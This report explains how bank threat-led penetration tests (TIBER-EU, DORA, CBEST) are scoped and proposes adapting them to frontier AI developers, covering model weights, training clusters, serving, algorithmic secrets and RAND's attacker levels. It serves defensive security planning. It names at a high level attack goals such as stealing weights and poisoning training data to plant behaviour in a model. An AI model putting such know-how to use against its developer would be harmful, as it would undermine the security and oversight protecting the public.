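# Scoping threat-led security tests around critical functions and an AI developer's most valuable assets

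## Threat-led security tests and what an AI developer has to protect

A threat-led security test is a covert, authorised attack on an organisation's live computer systems, modelled on the methods of attackers who might target it. Financial regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom use these tests on large banks and on the payment and trading systems that banks depend on. A hired team tries to break in and reach objectives, called flags, that the bank has agreed in advance. Almost nobody at the bank knows the test is under way.

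The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often called frontier AI developers, also hold assets that criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to steal or damage. A developer could use the banks' method, but it would first have to decide what the testers should target. In a bank's test, the scope defines those targets.

### How the tests work

In an ordinary penetration test, specialists look for technical weaknesses and configuration mistakes, often in a single system. The European Central Bank (ECB) considers such tests useful but incomplete, because they do not follow a targeted attack through the whole organisation. A threat-led test does follow one, and according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), it covers people, processes and technology together. The testers may therefore send a fraudulent email to an employee, exploit a careless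 approval procedure and then move through the network from the computer they have taken over.

Secrecy matters because the test also measures how well the organisation detects and responds to an attack. Security staff who knew about it would be more alert than usual, and would seem better at their jobs than they normally are. The testers work on live systems, since a copy might have different weaknesses. This risks crashing a service or exposing data, so the organisation can halt the test at any time.

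Three sets of rules matter most here:

- **TIBER-EU** is the common European framework, whose name stands for Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming. National authorities choose whether to adopt it, and tests normally take place about every three years.
- **DORA**, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, makes the tests a legal duty for the financial firms that authorities select. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which mirrors TIBER-EU's method and structure. EU law calls the exercise threat-led penetration testing, or TLPT.
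- **CBEST** is the British scheme, in use since 2014. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority run it together, and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out the procedure.

The parties are much the same in each. Inside the organisation, a small control team manages the test, and the defenders, known as the blue team, are not told about it. A threat intelligence provider studies who is likely to attack the organisation and what an outsider could find out about it. The red team testers base their attacks on that intelligence. A public authority follows the work throughout, and under TIBER-EU its test manager can refuse to recognise a test that breaks the rules. The intelligence provider must come from outside the organisation. TIBER-EU allows in-house testers only in exceptional cases, and DORA bars the EU's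 most significant banks from using them.

A European test has three phases. During preparation, which lasts at most six months, the organisation sets up the control team, defines the scope and hires the providers. The testing phase starts with roughly four weeks of intelligence gathering, followed by at least twelve weeks of active attack. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a leg-up, meaning information or access that lets them try the next step. In the closure phase, testers and defenders replay the attack together and the organisation plans its repairs. CBEST has four phases because it counts intelligence and penetration testing separately.

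A TIBER-EU test produces a list of weaknesses to fix, not a pass or fail. Some of the weaknesses such tests find are basic. The British regulators' 2025 review of CBEST results found that firms often failed to maintain strong configuration practices, American Banker reported in *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

### Four groups of assets

For a threat-led security test, an AI developer's valuable assets fall into four groups: stored model weights, training clusters, inference serving and algorithmic secrets. The groups overlap because the weights pass through both the training and the serving computers.

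**Stored model weights.** Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they combine the results of its spending on computing, data and research. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense, but to run the model still needs suitable hardware and the model's architecture (the structure that the numbers fill), which the weights themselves may reveal. The thief can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor or cut off how the stolen copy is used. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

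**Training clusters** are the large groups of connected computers on which a developer trains its models. An attacker might target them to steal checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training, or to sabotage the developer's work. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may be able to plant behaviour in the finished model, and one who can disrupt the machines can delay a competitor's or a rival state's most important project.

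**Inference serving.** Inference means running a trained model to answer requests from customers, staff or other software. Serving systems are hard to isolate because customers expect to reach them over the internet at any hour, and the machines need the weights to answer. An intruder could look for the weights or users' private requests, or change the answers users receive. Some attackers might only want to stop the service, since many businesses now build their products on a few models.

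**Algorithmic secrets** are unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. RAND calls them algorithmic insights and includes methods for training a model, improving it after the main training run and running it efficiently. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A stolen technique can therefore greatly reduce the hardware a thief needs to reach the same performance.

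The same paper compares the theft of model weights with the theft of techniques. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen technique is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineering skill to apply it, but it can then improve every later model they build. The paper concludes that certain insights are in some respects worth more than any single model. Insights are also harder to guard. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, whereas an engineer can remember a good idea or give it away in conversation.

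### What it means to compromise an asset

Security specialists describe the damage an attacker can do by naming the property that an asset has lost. The ECB links flags to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Authenticity is a common fourth property. It concerns whether a thing really comes from its supposed source, while integrity concerns whether someone has altered it. The examples below do not come from any test.

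| Security aspect | What its loss means | At a bank | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Someone reads or copies information without permission | An intruder copies customers' account records | An intruder copies a model's weights |
| Integrity | Someone changes data or a system without permission | An intruder alters the amount of a payment waiting to go out | An intruder alters the data on which a model is training |
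| Availability | A system does not work when people need it | Customers cannot pay by card | Customers' requests to a model go unanswered |
| Authenticity | A thing does not come from its supposed source | The bank accepts a payment order that an intruder wrote in a customer's name | A server loads an intruder's model file as if the developer had issued it |

Public work on AI developers' security has concentrated on the first row. Both RAND reports deal with theft and largely leave out integrity and availability. They are a good guide to what thieves would want and how they might get it, but anyone designing a test of sabotage or disruption at a developer will need other sources for much of the detail.

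### Attackers and defences on RAND's scales

A test modelled on real attackers needs a way to state how strong those attackers are. RAND's 2024 report introduced a scale of five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, describing the resources behind a single operation. For each capacity, it defined the security level, SL1 to SL5, that a system would need to withstand such an operation. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same attacker categories and worked out separate defences for algorithmic insights.

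| Attacker | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget, up to | Typical examples | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic professional attacks |
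| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | SL3: likely to stop crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to stop most standard operations by leading institutions |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

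Besides having more money and staff, attackers at OC4 and above can use state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications. RAND estimated that the leading cyber powers could each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer cannot treat an attack at that level as a remote possibility. RAND grouped insiders with teams of ten professional hackers at OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. A disgruntled researcher has far fewer resources than such a team but starts with access that the team would have to gain.

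The levels are rough thresholds along a continuum, and RAND offered its lists of defences as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard. RAND is less confident about the top level. It says an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations, while systems at lower levels are "likely" to stop most operations by the corresponding class of attacker. The attacker descriptions also date from 2024 and measure capacity in people. AI tools have since made it quicker to find software vulnerabilities and easier to deceive staff on a large scale, so a small team with $10,000 can probably do more now than the table indicates.

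### Why the scope matters

The scope of a threat-led test determines what it can find. It lists the organisation's most important functions, the systems that support them, and the flags, or targets, that testers try to reach in those systems. The testers may use almost any part of the organisation's technology as a way in, but their contract forbids them to add systems to the scope without authorisation. If an AI developer set only one flag, copying a weight file from storage, and the testers failed to reach it, the developer would learn something about that store but nothing about whether an intruder could corrupt a training run.

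No regulator, developer or researcher appears to have published a scope for a threat-led test of an AI developer, though developers may well have private ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related kind of scrutiny, in which independent auditors with access to non-public information would examine developers' safety and security practices, including their protection against theft. RAND's 2024 report calls for an SL3 organisation to hire an elite outside red team, fund it well, show it the design and code, and have it test insider threats.

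The proposal closest to a threat-led test is a project to write specifications for top-tier AI security red-teaming. It appears in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda that Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published in July 2026. They interviewed senior figures in the field, then held a workshop where 14 participants from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects. Seven other experts judged how difficult each project would be. The red-teaming specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared hub of security resources, with cost covering effort and difficulty as well as money. The project did not make the top ten for importance, so the experts seem to have seen it as a comparatively easy gain in a neglected area.

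In their chapter on elite red-teaming, Gekker and colleagues write that standards any organisation could use "do not yet exist". They say that commercial firms can imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but that none can fully simulate OC5. Gekker and colleagues want specifications that state the team's size and expertise, the length and budget of the exercise, and the permitted tactics, including malicious software, deception of staff and physical entry. To approximate an OC5 attacker, the developer would give the team a head start: insider credentials, inside knowledge of the systems, access to buildings, and the kind of network access that a secret software flaw would provide. Banks' testers get similar help, known as leg-ups, but usually only when they are stuck.

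The chapter also suggests deadlines for fixing the weaknesses a test finds, for example two weeks for an urgent one and four for a high-priority one, and a second test to check the repair. It names several AI-specific targets, including model-serving infrastructure, the software used to train models, and the access controls around training data and checkpoints. Another is the developer's internal AI tools, which an attacker who had taken them over might use to speed up the rest of the attack. The chapter does not specify particular systems within these areas or the evidence that would show a tester had reached them.

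Some of the authors would gain if developers adopted the idea. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. The paper's disclosure statement lists the red-teaming specifications among the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure and check whether the methods favoured the authors' interests. The high ranking is still weaker evidence than it would be from a disinterested group. The chapter's account of what is missing is easier to accept, because anyone could refute it by producing a published standard.

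Financial regulators have already written much of what such a specification would need, including a procedure for choosing flags. The ECB designed TIBER-EU for financial firms but allows its use in any sector.

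## How a bank's test scope is built from functions, systems and flags

A European bank uses a scope specification document to set out what its testers may target. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025), the bank starts with its critical or important functions, such as making payments to other banks, then identifies the systems that support them, and then the flags. If it started with its systems instead, it might pick the ones its security staff worry about most and miss an obscure one whose failure would stop payments.

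Under the European Commission's definition, a flag must lie in a system that supports one of these functions. Even a valuable file therefore qualifies as a flag only if the bank can connect it to a function on its list.

### Who writes the scope, and by when

The process starts when the public authority notifies the bank that it must carry out a test. Under the European Commission's rules, the bank has three months to send its first papers, including a project plan and a code name for the test. Once the authority has validated these, the bank forms its control team, which drafts the scope document. The bank's management body (its board or equivalent) must approve the draft, and the bank must submit it within six months of the notification. If the bank takes the full three months to send its first papers, the control team has less than three months to write the scope.

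Before the authority approves the document, the control team holds a scoping meeting with the authority's test manager. The ECB expects them to discuss at least the flags. The testers and the intelligence provider attend if the bank has already hired them. Otherwise they see the document later, so a bank may write its first flags without advice from the testers who will try to reach them. The authority approves the document if it is complete and would allow an appropriate and effective test. Intelligence gathering begins only after approval.

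De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, updated its template for the scope document, the *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document* (2026), in June 2026. The template calls for approval by the control team, a top executive and DNB's test team. DNB wants the text to be accessible to senior managers and, as far as possible, free of technical details that could identify the institution. Such a document cannot specify every target exactly, so the testers add the detail later in their attack plan.

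Under these rules the bank drafts the scope of its own test, and it may be tempted to leave out a system it knows is weak. It has to give a written reason for every critical function it excludes, and the authority can withhold approval. Both safeguards depend on the authority knowing the bank well enough to notice when a critical function, or an important system that supports one, is missing.

### Listing and choosing the functions

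The bank first lists all its critical or important functions, including those it does not plan to test. DORA's definition, which the ECB repeats in its guidance, covers a function in either of two cases:

- Disruption of the function would materially impair the firm's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services and activities.
- A stoppage, defect or failure in the function would materially impair the firm's continuing compliance with the terms of its authorisation or with its other duties under financial services law.

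A function here is an activity, not a machine. The word "materially" leaves room for judgement. The second case applies only to authorised financial firms, so an AI developer would need a substitute for it. Both cases concern the effects of a function stopping or going wrong. The bank considers theft of information later, when it sets its flags.

Many firms already rank their activities in a business impact analysis, which they use to plan for interruptions, and the ECB suggests starting from that. It wants banks to describe functions at a fairly high level and to merge related ones. Its rule of thumb is a maximum of ten functions for each tested organisation. A large bank may have more than one test can handle, and must then choose among them. Article 9(7) of the European Commission's regulation lists seven criteria for the bank to consider:

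1. how critical or important the function is, and how it could affect the financial sector and financial stability, both nationally and across the EU
2. its importance to the bank's day-to-day business
3. its exchangeability, which presumably means how easily something else could take its place
4. its connections with other functions
5. its geographical location
6. how far other organisations in the sector depend on it
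7. threat intelligence about it, where any is available

The article does not weight the criteria or set a score above which a function must be included, so two similar banks could defend different choices. Some criteria cover effects beyond the bank's own losses, so a function that earns little money may belong in the scope because other banks rely on it. The Commission adds in the preamble that a function's symbolic or political status can count.

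According to the ECB, the bank can also add non-critical components to the test scope, provided that they do not interfere with testing the critical functions. Its examples are pre-production, testing, backup and recovery systems.

The ECB warns that some functions in scope may go untested, because the final choice of scenarios depends on the threat intelligence. The European Commission requires the attestation, the certificate that the authority issues after the test, to list the functions in scope and identify any that the test did not cover. The attestation does not have to list the flags that the testers reached.

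### From functions to systems

The bank lists the systems that support each function it has chosen. The ECB's template first divides each function into subfunctions, and it has a column for explaining why each system matters. The bank also records whether an outside company provides each system, the company's name, and the jurisdictions where the bank uses the system.

A supplier may have to agree before anyone tests its machines, and the ECB recommends that banks write permission for testing into their service contracts. The jurisdictions help show which other authorities have an interest in the test. If a bank operates a critical function in several EU countries, the European Commission's rules let authorities in the other countries observe the test or assign a test manager to it.

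One system can support several functions. The ECB's blank template lists the placeholder "System 2" under two functions, each time with its own space for a flag. This is useful because the same system might need an availability flag for one function and a confidentiality flag for another. The repetition also highlights systems through which a single intrusion could damage several parts of the business.

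### What makes a flag usable

According to the ECB, the control team should set at least one flag for each system in scope. A high-level description is enough at this stage, but it has to cover the security aspect at stake, such as confidentiality or integrity, and an observable act that demonstrates the compromise. The ECB asks banks to explain what has to happen before a flag counts as reached.

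As a hypothetical example, "get into the payment system" would be a poor flag because the testers might obtain a login that let them view payments but not approve them, and the bank could reasonably dispute whether that counted. There would be less room for dispute if the flag were "Log in with the right to approve payments, and record the approval screen". Defenders reviewing the attack afterwards would also know exactly which event they should have prevented or noticed.

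The kind of proof testers need depends on which aspect of security they are testing. Reading a payment file, for instance, does not show that they could change it. An earlier scope template, the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2020), also linked proof to the security aspect.

European documents differ on how many aspects there are. The European Commission lists confidentiality, integrity, authenticity and availability. The ECB's scope guidance and DNB's template omit authenticity, although the ECB requires it in the testers' later attack plan. The omission often makes little difference, because a bank could, for example, classify a forged payment order under integrity and test for it in the same way. But firms under a legal duty to test may follow TIBER-EU only so far as it is consistent with the law, so a bank that copies the ECB's template for a DORA test should add authenticity to its list of options.

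### The ECB's example: interbank payments

The ECB illustrates the method with interbank payments, a critical function that it divides into two subfunctions. The table combines the ECB's two example tables and paraphrases the flags.

| Subfunction | Supporting system | Outside provider | Security aspect | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment services to major financial institutions | SWIFT network infrastructure | SWIFT | Availability | Show the ability to disrupt the internal SWIFT infrastructure, delaying or stopping transactions |
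| Payment services to major financial institutions | SWIFT gateway and web access | SWIFT | Integrity | Show the theft of funds by changing the accounts that receive them |
| Clearing house operations | Clearing system A | None | Not given | Not given |
| Clearing house operations | Clearing system B | None | Not given | Not given |

SWIFT is a network over which thousands of financial institutions exchange payment messages. The ECB includes payments to major institutions because those institutions need a steady flow of money to meet their obligations. An interruption could cause a shortage of cash and weaken confidence in the markets. The ECB includes clearing houses because they reduce the risk that one party to a trade fails to pay. For each system the bank would also enter a two-letter country code, which the example leaves blank.

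The first flag concerns availability. The ECB gives the SWIFT network's worldwide reach as the reason for including it, but the flag covers only the "internal" infrastructure, presumably the equipment on the bank's own side. This keeps the test away from other banks. The testers also only have to show that they could cause a disruption, without actually delaying any payments.

The second flag concerns the gateway, the controlled entry point through which the bank sends and receives SWIFT messages. The ECB's wording is "Demonstrate the theft of funds by changing the accounts receivable". In accounting, "accounts receivable" normally means money that customers owe, but here it seems to mean the accounts due to receive a payment. The flag specifies a security aspect and an act, but not how far the testers should go. They could alter a real payment, alter a dummy one, or only show that the payment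 details can be edited. The bank and the testers would need to agree on this before the attack began.

A bank could not copy the example as it stands. The two clearing systems have no flags, although the ECB's framework calls for at least one per system. Neither SWIFT flag concerns confidentiality, even though an intruder might want to read payment messages as well as change them.

### Showing harm without causing it

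The systems in scope are live, so the rules limit what testers may do on reaching them. Article 7 of the European Commission's regulation bars testers and intelligence providers from:

- destroying equipment of the bank or its technology suppliers without authorisation
- modifying their information or technology in an uncontrolled way
- intentionally compromising the continuity of critical or important functions
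- bringing out-of-scope systems into the test without authorisation
- disclosing the results without authorisation

The ECB adds that contracts should rule out blackmail and threatening or bribing employees. Real criminals can use all these methods, so the test is gentler than the attacks it is modelled on.

Article 7 bans modification only when it is uncontrolled, so testers can make a small, agreed change to prove a loss of integrity. Its ban on compromising continuity has no such exception. For an availability flag, testers therefore have to show that they could cause an outage without causing one, as with the ECB's SWIFT flag.

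Under the Bank of England's CBEST guide, the firm's control group may let testers reach a position from which they could launch a destructive attack, then have them stop before doing any damage.

Neither authority spells out what evidence would meet the two SWIFT flags, but one can construct examples. For the availability flag, the testers could gain administrator rights over the bank's SWIFT machines and leave a harmless marker file there. The control team would check the file and confirm that those rights would have let an attacker shut the machines down. For the integrity flag, the control team could set up a small payment between two of the bank's own accounts, and the testers would redirect it to a third. Nobody outside the bank would lose money or wait for a payment.

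Confidentiality is harder to test safely, because testers who copy real customer records have already caused a limited disclosure. The European Commission requires them to store and dispose of the data they collect securely, and to delete any passwords and keys they captured. A bank could avoid most of the exposure by planting an invented customer record among the real ones and making that record the flag.

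A test that stops once the testers have administrator rights shows that an intruder could switch a system off, but not how long payments would stop, whether the backup system would take over or how staff would cope. The Bank of England acknowledges that such a test does not have the same impact as a full one, and advises firms to explore destructive scenarios separately. It also says that some threats may be beyond the scope of a CBEST test, including physical attacks and distributed denial of service, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic from many machines. At the final review, the testers should remind the firm of whatever they left out so that it can consider a follow-up exercise with its business continuity staff.

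A test can cause an accident even when its flags are chosen carefully. The European Commission requires the control team to assess the risk that testers will interrupt critical activities or corrupt data. The team must also assess the risk from defenders, who might shut down an important system to contain what they think is a real attack.

### Changing the flags during a test

The flags in the scope document are preliminary because the bank writes them before it has the intelligence provider's findings, which may show that likely attackers want something else. The ECB allows changes after the intelligence work, while the testers draw up their plan, and again as the attack progresses. DNB is a little more cautious, writing that flags may change "in some cases".

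This flexibility makes the test more realistic, but it could let a bank avoid embarrassment by dropping a flag the testers were about to reach. Once the authority has approved the testers' plan, the European Commission requires both the head of the control team and the authority's test managers to agree to any change in scope, target systems or flags. The altered plan must still allow an effective test. After the test, the testers report which flags they reached, which they did not, and where they departed from the plan.

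The ECB says leg-ups from the control team should not give testers direct access to a flag or switch off security controls. Otherwise, the testers could reach the flag without showing that an attacker could have done so. The testers' report must list any leg-ups they received, so readers can tell which flags they reached without help.

### How CBEST sets the scope

The British scheme follows the same path from business activity to system to target, but gives the authorities more control at the start. In this scheme, an *important business service* is one that a firm provides to somebody else and whose disruption could cause serious harm. For the Bank of England, such harm includes intolerable harm to clients and risks to UK financial stability, the firm's soundness, the protection of policyholders and the orderly working of markets. An internal activity does not qualify, but the systems behind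 it may come into scope if they support an important business service.

The regulator chooses the services and starts drafting the scope document. The firm's control group then proposes the key systems behind each service, based on the assessed effect of losing them, and gives its reasons. Next, the two agree on "compromise actions", which are what the testers will try to do to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each system. The firm's executive sponsor signs off the result. The Bank of England allows roughly six weeks for the whole opening phase, including hiring providers, though it accepts that hiring can take longer.

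Compromise actions serve much the same purpose as European flags. The Bank of England also uses the word "flags", but for goals drawn from the intelligence provider's work on likely attackers. The testers must consider every agreed compromise action in their final plan and use the intelligence to prioritise them. For each step of an attack, the plan should state the target and the success criteria or expected result. CBEST therefore also includes an observable outcome, but it is set later than under the ECB's approach.

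Because the regulator picks the services, a British firm has less chance to leave out an awkward part of its business. But the firm still proposes the systems, and knows far more about them than the regulator does. The Bank of England therefore requires testers and intelligence providers to tell the regulator if they suspect a firm of manipulating the scope to exclude vulnerable or important systems. A provider may be reluctant to report a paying client, but it also needs the Bank's accreditation to do this work.

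### What the tests have found

British regulators publish a yearly summary of CBEST results. The latest came out on 21 January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* draws on 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructures. It groups the main weaknesses into five areas, without stating how many firms had each one:

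- **Infrastructure and data:** Some firms had unpatched or inconsistently configured systems, or weak encryption of stored data.
- **Identity and access:** Some allowed weak passwords, stored passwords in readable form or gave accounts more rights than they needed.
- **Detection and response:** Poorly tuned monitoring missed the early stages of attacks, and some firms struggled to spot data leaving the network.
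- **Network security:** Some firms did not properly separate critical systems from one another, or development systems from live ones.
- **Staff practices:** Employees fell for deceptive messages or kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was asking for help.

Most of these weaknesses lie on the way to a flag, not in the system that contains it. A password in a shared folder can help an intruder reach the payment system, the customer database or anything else it unlocks. A bank that repaired only the systems named in its scope document would leave many of these routes open. Flags are useful partly because they give testers a reason to try those routes.

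The tests most often imitated highly capable state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Common scenarios began with a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or an insider. The Bank of England counted 469 successful tactics, an average of about 36 per test. A single attack involves many small steps, so one test can produce many successes. The count does not show what share of attempts succeeded or how many of the agreed targets the testers reached.

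Earlier reviews gave similar advice. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* urged firms to strengthen basic security practices, and the Bank's *2024 CBEST Thematic* repeated this and identified four common weaknesses in identity and access control. The repetition suggests that the problems are widespread, but it does not prove that the same firms failed to fix them, because each review covers only the firms that took part in that cycle. European authorities do not appear to have published a comparable review of TIBER-EU tests that states how many tests it covers.

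A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and wanted firms to combine them with continuous, automated checks of their defences. The criticism applies at least as strongly to TIBER-EU, because a bank may replace many of the systems in its scope document in the roughly three years between tests.

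## Which functions of an AI developer would count as critical

A European bank starts scoping a test from a legal definition of a critical or important function. For Dutch institutions, DNB also lists the potential critical functions of each financial sector in its general overview of threats to that sector. An AI developer has no such list, and the banks' definition fits it poorly because it depends on what happens when an activity stops or goes wrong, while a thief can copy a model without interrupting any activity.

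### Four candidate functions

A function is an activity, so a developer would first have to restate its valuable assets as things it does. One way of doing this gives four candidates:

- **Custody of weights:** storing, copying and moving a model's weights, and controlling who can use them.
- **Training:** turning data and computing power into a model, including any later rounds of training.
- **Serving:** running finished models for customers and for the developer's own staff and software.
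- **Research:** devising and testing the techniques that go into future models.

Custody differs from the other functions because customers do not buy it and a developer may never have thought of it as a separate activity. There is a rough precedent in finance, where the European Commission normally requires tests of central securities depositories, which keep the master records of who owns shares and bonds. The danger is different for an AI developer because a thief who copies a model's weights has the model, whereas copying a depository's records does not transfer the shares.

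The British CBEST scheme would give a shorter list of critical functions. It starts from the services a firm provides to others, so only serving models would clearly qualify. Systems used for custody, training or research could be in scope only if they supported serving.

### Applying the banks' definition literally

If an AI developer applied DORA's definition without the references to finance, serving models to customers would qualify. When customers' requests go unanswered, the developer loses income and its customers' products stop working.

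Training would probably qualify too, because a developer that could not train models for many months would fall behind its competitors. A short stoppage might not be serious enough. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Such a pause delays training, but customers can keep using existing models. Research is even harder to fit under the definition, since an interruption of a few weeks might never appear in the developer's accounts.

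Custody of the model weights would count as critical because the developer could no longer serve the model if an intruder deleted every copy. But the definition does not cover the need to keep the weights from other people. An intruder who only copies them does not interrupt service to customers or delay the next training run, and the developer may not notice the theft. The harm falls on outsiders if the thief removes the model's safeguards and uses it to attack them.

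The definition also covers sabotage poorly. Its first case requires a "disruption", and the word "defective" appears only in the second, which concerns compliance with the law. If an intruder slips corrupted data into a training run, the run may finish on schedule and produce a model that seems to work. The developer could argue that the "soundness" of its services has suffered, but it would have to count an apparently normal run as a disruption.

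One could defend the definition by treating theft as a failure of custody, which matters under the second case if it puts the developer in breach of its legal duties. This has some force, because AI developers now have such duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company means to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. For the EU, it summarizes how OpenAI ensures "adequate cybersecurity protection" for its most capable models. A developer that let its weights leak through carelessness might well fall short of that standard.

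But a developer could protect its weights adequately, break no law, and still lose them to a leading state's top-priority operation. The harm to the public would be just as great as if the developer had broken the law. Under a test based on legal breach, custody would also be critical in some countries and not in others, and that could change whenever a legislature amended a statute.

### Where banks' tests deal with theft

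Banks' tests cover theft, but only after the bank has chosen which functions to test. The European Commission requires the threat intelligence report to contain at least three complete attack scenarios, including one with a loss of availability, one with a loss of integrity and one with a loss of confidentiality. A bank's testers therefore always have a theft scenario to consider.

That scenario still has to involve a function on the bank's list. In DNB's template, the institution must state for each flag which kind of compromise "will cause a threat to the CIFs", meaning its critical or important functions. Copied customer records could threaten a bank's functions, for instance if customers lost confidence and moved their money. It is harder to name a function of an AI developer that copied weights would threaten, since the developer can carry on training and serving models as before.

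The Commission's regulation defines "sensitive information" to include intellectual property and confidential business data that could harm a firm "and its ecosystem" if malicious people obtained them. It uses the term in dealing with the risks of giving outsiders access and the contents of test reports, but not in setting out how to choose functions.

DNB allows institutions to add other functions to the scope if they think it appropriate, so a developer following DNB's template could include custody of its weights. This would be unreliable, because a bank has to explain leaving out a function only if that function is critical. A developer worried about its weight storage could choose not to test it, without giving a reason.

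### A repaired definition

A better definition for AI developers would keep DORA's two cases and add a third for theft and tampering. No regulator has adopted the following wording, which adapts DORA's. An activity would be a critical function if at least one of these statements were true:

1. Disruption of the activity would materially impair the developer's financial performance, or the soundness or continuity of its services and activities.
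2. A stoppage, defect or failure in the activity would materially impair the developer's compliance with the laws on AI and security that apply to it.
3. Theft of information that the activity holds or uses, or tampering with anything it holds, uses or produces, could cause serious harm to people outside the developer, even if the activity carried on normally.

The third case covers custody of the weights because of what a thief could do with them, and training because corrupted data could produce a model that harms its users. It is worded with "could", while the first two use "would", because the harm depends on what the intruder does next. If it used "would", a developer could argue that a thief might never use the model.

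Harm to outsiders already counts in finance. DNB supplements the legal definition with a shorter one of its own, covering core services whose disruption could affect Dutch financial stability or the institution's customers, among other things. But that definition still requires a disruption, a condition the repair removes for theft and tampering.

The developer and whoever approves the test's scope would also have to agree on what counts as serious harm. One possible threshold comes from OpenAI's framework, which covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Those risks can arise while OpenAI is developing or storing a model as well as when people use it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mainly covers even greater harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation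 of global systems.

OpenAI's threshold is the better one for setting a scope, because including a function unnecessarily makes the test larger and more expensive, while wrongly leaving one out means nobody tests the defences around something that could help to kill hundreds of people. Neither threshold allows an exact calculation, since nobody can predict how many deaths would follow the theft of a particular model.

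In practice, which functions count as critical would depend largely on what the model can do. Anthropic's policy recommends stronger protection for more dangerous models. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need precautions against opportunistic theft. If a model could replace scarce experts in designing new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

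Custody of a developer's best model might therefore pass the third test even if custody of an old, weak model fails it. A developer that has already published a model's weights no longer needs to keep them secret, but it would still need to stop intruders from replacing the public copy with an altered one.

### Running the seven criteria over the four functions

The table shows how the four candidate functions rate against the European Commission's seven criteria for choosing functions. The ratings are judgements, not the results of a published assessment.

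| Criterion | Custody of weights | Training | Serving | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on the sector and on financial stability, reinterpreted as impact on the public | High: a thief could misuse the model | High: tampering could affect every user of the model | High: an outage could stop many businesses' products | Medium: a thief needs computing power to use a technique |
| Day-to-day importance | Low, unless the weights become unavailable | Medium | High | Medium |
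| Exchangeability | Hard to replace | Hard to replace | Depends on how easily customers can switch | Hard to replace |
| Connections with other functions | High: training produces the weights and serving uses them | High | High | High: training uses its results |
| Geographical location | Little help | Little help | Some help | Little help |
| Dependence of other organisations | Low | Low in the short term | High | Low |
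| Threat intelligence | States have reason to steal the weights | States have reason to delay a rival | Varies with who uses the service | States have reason to steal the techniques |

**Exchangeability** applies well to AI developers. For serving, the developer can ask how quickly its customers could switch to another company's model. For custody and research, it has to consider the thief's alternatives, because stealing the weights gains a thief little if an equally capable model is free to download, but much more if nothing comparable is available.

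**The dependence of other organisations** also carries over if the developer looks beyond its own sector, since hospitals, banks and software companies may all rely on the same model. Serving the model scores high on this criterion, but custody of the weights scores almost nothing because no customer's daily work depends on the weights staying secret. The criterion of **connections with other functions** needs no change.

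The nearest equivalents of **financial stability** for an AI developer are public safety, national security and the continuity of essential services that use its models. The Commission's remark that a function can matter for its symbolic or political status applies without much change, because if a foreign government stole a leading model, it would be a political event as well as a commercial loss.

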